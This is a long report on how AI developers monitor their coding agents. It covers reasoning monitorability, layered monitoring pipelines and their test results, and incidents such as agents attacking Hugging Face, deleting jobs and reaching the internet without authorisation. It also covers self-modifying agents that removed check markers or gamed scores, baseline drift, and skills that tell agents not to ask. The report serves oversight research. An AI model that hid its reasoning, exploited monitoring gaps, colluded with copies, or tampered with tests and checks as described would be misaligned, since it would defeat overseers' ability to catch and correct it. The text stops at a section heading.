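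Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models ordinary questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described a quiet room and still gave the right answer. But that question needed little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task in unrelated text. The need to write out reasoning for difficult tasks is also becoming a weaker safeguard, because Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

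OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded its monitors mostly in tests that told it to, and that overall it breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The finding that Astra is harder to monitor is still more credible than most developers' claims, because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own product. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* gives very high odds that within a year, reading a model's reasoning will no longer serve its present purpose. That forecast rests on one sharp decline between two models, and OpenAI doesn't yet know whether it can reverse the cause.

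Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though in several tests the gain came from quirks of the test rather than clearer behaviour. OpenAI expects that monitors would detect many kinds of severe, destructive harm from actions alone. Actions are much weaker evidence of deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

A company can usually detect and reverse an agent's changes to tests, logs and permissions without knowing why the agent made them. If an agent lowers a test's pass mark, for example, a monitor can compare the old number with the new one, and the company can restore the old one. The agent's reasoning matters more when it writes a new test that is too weak, because the monitor has no earlier version to compare the test with.

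## What has pattern monitoring caught and missed in practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic both use pattern monitoring on the agents that write their code. Both have published figures on it, most of which describe how much the monitors read. Evidence of what the monitors miss comes from deliberate tests and from incidents that people noticed in other ways.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read the full session after the agent had acted, including what the agent saw, what it did and its reasoning. A person reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local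 set-ups.

The monitor found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one session it found, an agent that had received hundreds of automated requests for the time began replying with instructions meant to manipulate whatever was sending them. Monitoring didn't establish why. OpenAI thought the behaviour looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while some readers thought the model was trying to make the requests stop.

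By then, the system had run for five months and monitored tens of millions of sessions. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 of them set off an alert of moderate severity, and many of those were deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one properly. Since harm is rare and most alerts are usually false, a monitor that raises so few must be either very accurate or set to ignore a lot.

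The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can recognise serious cases. If it would recognise all of them, then by the rule of three, 10 million sessions without such an alert put the upper limit at about 3 serious cases. The absence of alerts sets no limit on any kind of scheming that the monitor can't recognise at all.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is a useful check, but it doesn't give the miss rate, because employees tend to report what is easy to see. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, blatantly in 20 and subtly in 80. If the monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and 8 of the subtle ones, and employees report 10 of the blatant ones, the monitor has flagged every reported case but only 28% of all cases.

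The check would work if employees' reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour and there were enough of them. With ten reports and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. OpenAI's summary figures don't include the number of reports.

When the figures came out, one critic raised a version of this objection, asking how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to escape it. A researcher who worked on the monitor replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect this in the model's reasoning. He also called testing the monitor a high priority. His reply was reasonable in March, but it depends on models writing down their plans. It is weaker after OpenAI's later findings about GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is shorter and less revealing.

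### Should a developer's strongest model watch its siblings?

Another objection was to using the newest model to monitor a copy of itself. If that model began to scheme, the monitoring copy might deliberately not report the other. Oversight would then depend on the agents' good intentions, which the monitor was meant to avoid.

The OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it. He still thought it made sense, on balance, to use mainly the most powerful models. In practice, he said, several monitors, including older models, read each session. The misalignment OpenAI saw was mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it, which gives one copy no obvious reason to protect another.

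The disagreement is about which failure is more likely. A weaker monitor may not understand what a stronger agent is doing, which is already a problem today. Collusion between copies of the same model is still hypothetical, but it would make the monitor fail in the sessions that matter most. Using several different models to read each session reduces both risks but takes more computing power.

Anthropic has published a little evidence on collusion. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts from settings where Claude models had graded or monitored the new model. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the models' scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. Anthropic also ran small tests in which one copy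 of the model could overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. These tests are weaker evidence than the transcripts chosen independently of the scores, because another Claude model graded most of the tests and Anthropic calls the scenarios probably not very realistic.

### Anthropic's layers

Anthropic mostly uses older models to monitor newer ones, and it splits the review into several stages. The April update describes how this monitoring worked for most internal users.

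1. One monitor reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers all such output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use.
2. A second monitor also reads the material that the agent received. It checks 25% of the steps in which an agent on a common program takes an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic. It also checks everything that the first monitor flagged.
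3. Further software removes common kinds of false alarm. For the second monitor, it discards about 95% of the flags.
4. A model summarises what is left and picks out the most worrying cases. Around 30 summaries a week from the second monitor reach a researcher. Counting both monitors, researchers read about 50 sessions a week themselves.

Checking a quarter of the steps covers more than a quarter of the work, because the second monitor also sees what came before each step it checks. If the software samples steps independently, a session with k actions has at least one checked with probability 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 94% for ten actions. In a long session, the second monitor misses an average of three actions after the last one it checks. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a 200-step session has only a 33% chance of having at least one step sampled, so the second monitor would see nothing of two in three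 such sessions unless the first monitor flagged them.

The later stages cover far less traffic. In April the second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. That is 10,000 flags per million exchanges, of which about 500 pass the filter. The number that people read depends on how much time they have, so it doesn't grow with the number of agents. Even if each of the roughly 30,000 agents working on Anthropic's most-used platform in August had run only one session a week, people would have read about one session in 600. They read the sessions that models had ranked as most worrying, which was much more useful than reading a random sample of that size, provided the ranking was good.

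The pipeline found several of the most dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But its ranking sometimes failed. In two incidents the model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and although the monitor flagged both, no summary of either reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the later stage dropped them because it focuses on a short list of routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research. That stage could easily also drop a case where an agent lowers the pass mark of an ordinary test, since the edit is minor by that standard.

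### How the monitors did in tests

Anthropic also tested the second monitor on sessions with known right answers. These results are for the version in use in April, which reasons before deciding.

| Test | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Best strategy that a human tester from METR devised | About 0% |
| The tester's medium-effort strategies | 7.5 of 10 |
| Attacks that a model devised | 14 of 15 |
| Real sessions chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
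| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% |
| The same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless work | 63% |
| The same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |

The monitor catches most attacks but almost none of one kind, so its real detection rate depends on which kind an agent would try. The long sessions are also a concern, because agents increasingly work for hours and harmless work then surrounds any harmful step. Anthropic notes that the last row is a harder test than actual use, because the monitor reads a session many times as it grows and will usually see a harmful step before much has followed it.

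Anthropic ran only a small test of the later stage, placing five sessions from an internal exercise among a day of normal traffic. Four reached the researchers. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such sessions that reach researchers runs from about 38% to 96%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many true alerts each change removes.

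A tester from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat its monitors. METR (2026) reported in June that the tester fooled or disabled them with modest effort. The monitors would have raised an alarm almost immediately if they had also had access to the tester's notes and brainstorming. Because the models of that time had to plan in writing, METR concluded that they would find the monitors very hard to defeat. Anthropic adds that its models did not name the main weaknesses when asked to guess them, but it admits that the arrangement relies to a significant extent on keeping those weaknesses secret.

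Anthropic has a further argument for why imperfect monitoring may be enough. Suppose a misaligned model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If a model attacks independently with probability p at each of n opportunities, the probability that it attacks exactly once is largest when p is 1/n. Even then, it is only 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as n grows, so the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice. Repeated attacks are easier to catch. If a monitor has an independent 70% chance of recognising each attack, it recognises at least one of three with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%.

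The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. They wouldn't be if the model attacked the same way each time and the monitor couldn't detect that kind of attack, as in the first row of the table. The argument also helps only when the company can recover from the first attack, a limit that Anthropic accepts. Within those limits the argument is sound, and it applies especially well to careless behaviour, because an agent that is reckless once will probably be reckless again.

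By August the second monitor was a newer model, but the sampling shares had not changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) reviews the company's August report and praises the first stage. He notes that the later stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also lost most of the true alarms in two of the tests. He objects most strongly to predictable gaps. Anthropic did not monitor some kinds of work, and it acknowledged that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps. If every kind of output had a small random chance of being checked, an agent could not know that any area was safe from checks. The 0.02% sample of all traffic was a step in that direction, but Anthropic says it did not apply the sample consistently.

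### A promise tied to the speed of research

Anthropic has committed to much broader monitoring, which it calls "eyes on everything", by the time its models speed up research enough to reach its policy's threshold of doubled progress. According to the wording thezvi quotes, the company will collect and keep logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to analyse them. The analysis is meant to find security threats, worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and training that departs from the published principles for Claude.

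This would fill many of the gaps described above, so it matters when the promise takes effect. Anthropic's August report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that the threshold had not been met but that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR's November review found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that the two positions are close. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

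Both statements can be true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR's estimate of the speed-up could be off by far more than 0.03 in either direction, so nobody can identify the date when a duty that begins at exactly 2 takes effect. Rodriguez reads Anthropic's latest stock-market filing as saying that the company has now crossed the threshold, which goes further than the company's statement that it "may imminently meet" it. According to her, Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

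The company calls the threshold an early warning of a much steeper acceleration, in which a year brings the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in resources. On that view, a few months' delay in completing the monitoring may do little harm. The counterargument is that comprehensive logs take time to build and are most useful if they begin before the acceleration, because they can then serve as a baseline. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed the threshold will be too late to record that baseline.

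Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use with frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. This is an improvement on the arrangement in the August report, but it still doesn't cover everything.

### What the overseers saw, and when

The worst failures of 2026 happened in places that the monitors barely covered. Anthropic stated in its April update that its offline monitoring left out reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) and most evaluations. The company kept logs of most of this work so it could investigate later if needed.

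In the same month, Claude models in an outside firm's test environment began reaching real computer systems because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic found the three incidents, each involving a different model, only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of its own troubles led it to search old transcripts. Anthropic says the models were running without the monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. By thezvi's count, 141,006 runs had unintended internet access. If each incident was a single run, a random check of 0.2% of those runs would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the three.

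The delay was about three months, though the evidence was in the logs throughout. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the same pattern in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, in which a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. If that is right, a monitor that read the reasoning during the run could have caught the problem. Anthropic's explanation is similar. The company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

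In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, the outside firm, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. They had asked the question once before, and according to the letter, Anthropic's first response did not address it.

In a smaller incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use the company neither recorded nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were missing, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the document. Anthropic believes the agent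 meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

The same blog describes a longer gap in a different safeguard. For eleven months, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so the people in charge had no sign that the classifiers were off. A later search of the saved conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. A company can detect such a failure by sending a known test case through the monitor every day and raising an alarm if no alert comes back.

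OpenAI's most serious case involved many agents at once. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. It then moved to contain them.

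METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Pattern monitoring across sessions should be good at finding this kind of behaviour. Isolated agents should send one another no messages, so a simple count would have triggered an alarm thousands of messages before the end. A monitor that judged each session separately might have seen only an agent reading and writing files. METR was able to work from the records afterwards, which suggests that the main thing missing in July was a person or program comparing them in time.

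OpenAI's figure of 99.9% was for internal coding traffic, whereas these agents were taking part in an evaluation, so the figure may have been accurate but irrelevant to them. In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US government's health insurance system for older people, in June, and the company learned of it only in August, at least a month later. For someone whose records are on such a system, that delay matters far more than the share of coding sessions monitored.

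### What has to follow an alert

A monitor reduces harm only if someone acts on what it finds. The total delay is

time to raise the alert + time to read it + time to decide + time to stop the agent.

OpenAI's 30-minute figure is roughly the time until a person looks at a serious case. In that time, 1,200 agents that each act every twenty seconds would take 108,000 more actions. A faster monitor helps little if the alert then waits for someone with the authority to stop the work.

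Human reviewers can also misjudge an alert. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer. A model could pass these tasks by cheating, and the company believes that training on them makes a model more willing to misbehave elsewhere. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each one the software flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairs.

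Anthropic handled an earlier case better. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits and changed the tasks. This worked because the company had kept an earlier version, someone had recognised a pattern across many answers, and the people in charge were willing to lose three days of training.

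Anthropic's procedure in April for handling suspicious behaviour by its own agents was less definite. Staff report the case on internal Slack, then weigh how much effort it deserves. An investigation may lead them to undo the damage, search for similar actions, add a safeguard or change the training. They are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. The company had not measured how well these investigations work, and it expected them to catch blatant misalignment more reliably than subtle cases. Putting less effort into small problems is sensible for ordinary faults but risky for changes to tests and logs, because these look small until something depends on them.

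Companies are also limited in how they can use what their monitors find, because a model trained to avoid setting off a monitor may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it. When Anthropic added a real-time monitor to its training tasks in August, it modified the design to avoid rewarding evasion.

For evaluations, the company now uses a classifier that checks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to do much the same, with a monitor that is given the permitted scope of the exercise. Automatic stopping suits evaluations because ending one by mistake does little harm, whereas stopping an agent halfway through a change to a live database could itself cause damage.

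### Who has the authority to stop?

Carlucci and colleagues say a company has lost control when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. So a correct order to stop an agent can still fail if it arrives after the harmful output. They say such delays happen mainly because the signal waits in a queue, or because the company takes too long to decide after the right person sees it.

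Code review has the same problem. The monitors in the study read sessions after the work is finished, so a warning about a change may arrive after a reviewer has merged it. A company could fix this by making the merge wait for the monitor's result. For most changes, the wait would be short compared with a human review.

For their findings on governance, they combined public documents, including the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, into a description of a generic AI developer. They then asked who operates each safeguard, and on what information. For four important duties the documents named nobody:

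- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents.

The second duty corresponds to an obligation in California law, so outsiders would expect to be able to check it. The documents also named someone with authority to expand a model's use, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but no one with authority to restrict it.

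A company may well have people in these roles without saying so, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, so somebody clearly had the authority to do that. But that decision came after a public attack on another company. Stopping is harder when the alert is ambiguous, a release would be delayed and nobody outside would know. An engineer who doesn't know whether they are allowed to stop the agents will probably ask first, and the agents will keep working while the engineer waits for an answer.

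Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly disclose how long they take to intervene after an alert. The public would see summary figures, and an auditor would see the details in confidence. This would be more informative than another coverage percentage, since neither company has published a full set of response times. The July incident provides one example, in which intervention took days.

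### The precedent of automated trading

Stock markets have for years used software that trades too fast for anyone to approve each order. The 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, shows what can happen when warnings reach people who have no duty to act on them. The account below is based on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

Before 1 August 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of Knight Capital's eight servers but missed the last one, which still held an old, unused function. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. In the roughly 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent out a huge number of orders while processing 212 from customers. Knight made more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

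So the firm had almost an hour and a half of warning. But nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Engineers first responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers then began to run the old function too. Knight had no adequate written procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians had to look for the fault while the system kept trading.

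The European Union's rules for automated trading, which took effect in 2018, address most of these failures. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, and the firm needs a process for acting on it as soon as possible. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once. Compliance staff must either have access to it or be in constant direct contact with someone who does. Separate automatic limits on price, value and volume block unusual orders before they reach the market.

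These rules specify who watches, set a time limit for the alert and ensure that someone can stop the system. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues read left most of these points unspecified for AI agents. A developer could adopt the same structure without waiting for better monitors, because it concerns people and authority more than detection.

The five-second limit would be harder to copy. A trading firm can check its orders against a fixed limit in a fraction of a second, but a model may have to read a long session to judge whether an agent has weakened a test. Some signals from agents are as simple to check as a trading limit, though. A program needs only seconds to count messages between isolated agents, internet connections from a sealed environment, or edits to protected files.

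A kill switch also does not reverse completed trades, and Knight had to sell the shares it had bought by mistake. Similarly, stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo changes it has already made to a script. If other agents have loaded the changed script, the company has to find them, stop them and check the work they did with it.

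## What goes wrong when the AI can change what it is judged against?

Every way of overseeing an agent compares its behaviour with some standard, such as a monitor's baseline, a test's pass mark, or a code reviewer's sense of what normal code looks like. An agent that changes its own tooling can shift all three, often without intending to weaken oversight. The agent that wrote a note about skipping the full test suite after small edits was only trying to save time. But once it has followed the note for hundreds of sessions, skipped tests look normal against a baseline drawn from those sessions.

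### An agent that rewrites its own program

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program while the model's weights stay fixed. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change helps. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

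1. The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. A selection program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new version.
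4. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest versions attempt another 140.
5. Any version that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These scores are now largely dated because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least part of the gain was real, because the version developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to develop it.

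The researchers then gave the system a different goal. Its agents sometimes invented records of tests they had never run, and the researchers wanted versions that didn't. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that helped build the system, explains that the false record became part of what the agent read, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. To score the versions, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

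One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers the check looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing even though the agent still invented tool calls. The best version that hadn't gamed the check scored 1.67, so choosing by score alone would have selected the version that had.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which gamed the check more often when they could see it. Hiding the code wasn't enough, because the markers came from other code the agents could edit.

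The archive helped people trace what had happened because it records each version's parent and the exact changes between them. A comment in the relevant edit described it as a move to a structured format, which sounds like tidying up. A reviewer who saw only the diff might have accepted the edit, but it looks much more suspicious next to a sudden jump to a perfect score.

### How often do such edits occur?

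*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) searched the published records of five systems for edits that compromise how an agent runs, scores, records or selects its own versions. "Harness" is a common name for an agent's tooling. The paper counts such edits as tampering regardless of intent. In its opening example, a large and mostly harmless change contains two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0.

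At least one such edit appeared in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. Across the five systems, the share ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. Many of the edits lasted. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents still carried 3.5 on average, and some dated from the first ten rounds.

The model GPT-5.6 Luna made these judgements, and there are no verified labels for the real edits to check them against. Wang and colleagues tested Luna by planting harmful edits and harmless lookalikes in real changes. It found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the lookalikes. If a round contained ten harmless edits and Luna flagged each independently at that rate, it would wrongly flag at least one in 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%, of rounds. Ordinary edits are probably less confusing than deliberate lookalikes, so the real rate of false findings may be much lower. The audit is good evidence that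 the problem occurs in several systems, but weak evidence of how often it occurs.

Later systems let agents edit more. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the selection program out of the agent's reach and left giving it access to them for future work. Hyperagents lets the agent edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Luna flagged something in 73.6% of Hyperagents' rounds, and 59% of those findings concerned the code that evaluates results. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that wider access caused the higher rate.

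*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. That leaves no natural pause to test each new version.

### Raising a score without touching the test

An agent can also defeat a test that it can't change. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

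(strong model after weak teaching − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher).

Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000.

Some agents also raised the score in ways nobody had planned for. On maths tasks, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and skipped the teacher. On a coding task, the strong model was supposed to predict whether a piece of code was correct, but an agent ran the code against some tests and read off the answer. Staff detected and disqualified these entries.

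Anthropic had kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspace and scored their submissions on a separate server. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. Stricter write protection wouldn't have helped either, because the agents left the scoring code alone and exploited the difference between what the score measured and the actual goal.

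The method that scored 0.97 on chat tasks scored 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on coding. It brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. So even a score that nobody has gamed can be a poor guide to how a change will work in use.

### Slow drift

Suppose the invented fleet's agents edit existing tests 4 times a day, and the rate rises by 0.1 each day. After 40 days it has doubled to 8. Two monitors compare each week's daily average with a baseline and ignore differences below 1. One uses the previous week's average as its baseline, while the other keeps the original baseline of 4.

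| Week | Average edits a day | Deviation from the previous week | Deviation from the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

The monitor with the fixed baseline should raise an alarm at the end of week 2, while the other monitor isn't expected to raise one. If the rise continued for a year, the agents would edit tests about 40 times a day, ten times the original rate, and the weekly deviation would still be 0.7.

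These figures leave out random variation. At 5 edits a day, a weekly average has a standard error of √(5/7), or about 0.85, so the resetting monitor would sometimes raise an alarm by chance. A reviewer who then compared the two weeks would find a rise no bigger than chance often produces, and might well dismiss it.

If a rate rises by d a day and the monitor compares successive periods of r days, the expected deviation is d × r. The monitor is therefore likely to miss any rise slower than its threshold divided by r, which here is 1/7, or 0.14 edits a day. Monthly resets would lower that limit to about 0.03. The cumulative-sum rule has the same weakness if an engineer keeps re-estimating the normal mean from recent data.

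Checks on single changes can also miss drift. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises agents' tooling. A check rejected any edit if the agent could no longer solve a task it had solved before. Five edits of the same type passed while their side effects built up, too small for the check to detect. The sixth brought a 14.0% drop in performance, although no single edit had broken the rule.

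### New models and old baselines

A baseline can also become wrong as soon as a company installs a new model. Carlucci and colleagues count a mismatch between safeguards and the abilities of the model in use as a hazard in its own right.

Suppose the old model edited tests 4 times a day, and its successor writes twice as much code. Eight edits a day may now be normal, so a monitor that uses the old baseline will constantly raise false alarms. Developers could measure a new baseline during the successor's first month, but anything it does wrong that month would become part of the baseline. If 3 of its 8 daily edits weaken a test, the monitor will not flag three weakened tests a day as unusual.

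To avoid this, a company can give both models the same tasks and compare what they do. Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler proposed something similar in a 2023 research agenda on supervising AIs that improve AIs. A program would collect text from a model and its precursor, group it by meaning and calculate how much of each group came from each model. If 90% of a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the newer model, its training has probably made it more favourable to geese. With this method, nobody has to guess beforehand what might have changed.

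The agenda was mainly about models that select or rewrite the training data for their successors. If a model has a slight bias, it may remove texts that contradict the bias because it rates them as implausible. The next model learns from what is left and becomes more biased. If each round strengthened the bias by 20%, ten rounds would make it about six times as strong (1.2¹⁰). Comparing each model only with its predecessor would show a 20% change every time, much as the resetting monitor kept giving 0.7. The company also needs to compare each new model with a fixed early one.

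Pope was proposing research and had no results yet. But the concern has since become more practical, because agents now write much of the code that trains and tests their successors.

### When agents' work becomes the reviewers' standard

People's standards can drift too. A reviewer learns what a normal test looks like partly from the tests already in the codebase, and agents tend to copy the style of the code around them. If agents write most new tests and many of those check very little, another weak test won't stand out. A reviewer may approve it in good faith, and the next agent may imitate it.

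The evidence for this is indirect. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that handles a model's output. Someone who works on such a project every day may come to think that much coverage is enough, but the audits didn't examine what reviewers think. To find out, a company could give reviewers the same set of weak tests every six months, mixed in with ordinary ones, and see whether they reject fewer of them over time.

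### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Agents also take standards from instructions that other people or agents wrote. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. One line in a popular skill can remove an approval step for every agent that loads it.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, looked for such lines in 1.53 million different English-language skills from public GitHub repositories. They searched for 36 patterns, such as "without asking", and found 1.37 million candidate sentences, bullet points, table cells and lines of code. They labelled 2,097 of these by hand as loosening human oversight, tightening it or doing neither, then trained a classifier to label the rest.

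About 88,000 skills, or 5.8%, contained at least one instruction that loosened oversight, while 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. In the hand-labelled sample, the most common ways of loosening oversight were options that suppress permission prompts (33.9%), instructions to go ahead without confirmation (27.4%) and instructions not to stop (16.0%). Most of the loosening instructions (70.1%) applied unconditionally rather than only in specific settings, such as automated test runs.

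Most of these lines are there for convenience, and Sanko and Tian saw no sign of intent to harm. But a skill's author can't know where other people will use it. Loosening instructions were also more common where mistakes matter more. Among skills with the same amount of language about oversight, those that install packages or run commands with administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one.

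Users rarely correct the skills they copy. When people edited a copied skill, they left its oversight instructions unchanged in 93.4% of cases. But 2.4% of the affected groups of near-identical skills account for half of all affected copies, so fixing a small number of popular originals would help a lot.

Security scanners currently help little. The better of two scanners caught 46% of the instructions that loosen oversight, and only 27% of its flags were correct. Both scanners often flagged safeguards, such as an instruction not to approve changes automatically. When Sanko and Tian asked the language model that the scanners use about oversight instead of malicious content, it caught 61% of the loosening instructions, and 71% of its flags were correct.

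The count of 88,000 is more likely too low than too high. The classifier missed more loosening instructions than it wrongly added, and the initial search probably found only about a third of them, though that estimate is very uncertain. The labels also depend on one person's judgement, and a language model gave a second opinion on about half of them. Most importantly, the study covers only the instructions in skills, and nobody checked whether agents followed them.

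If they do obey, a skill can weaken a baseline as well as remove a prompt. Once such a skill has spread, a company that starts recording how often its agents ask for approval will record a low number as normal. An attacker could exploit the same route. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, poisoning just a few training tasks can cause a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks in later, harmless tasks.

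### Keeping the standard out of the agent's reach

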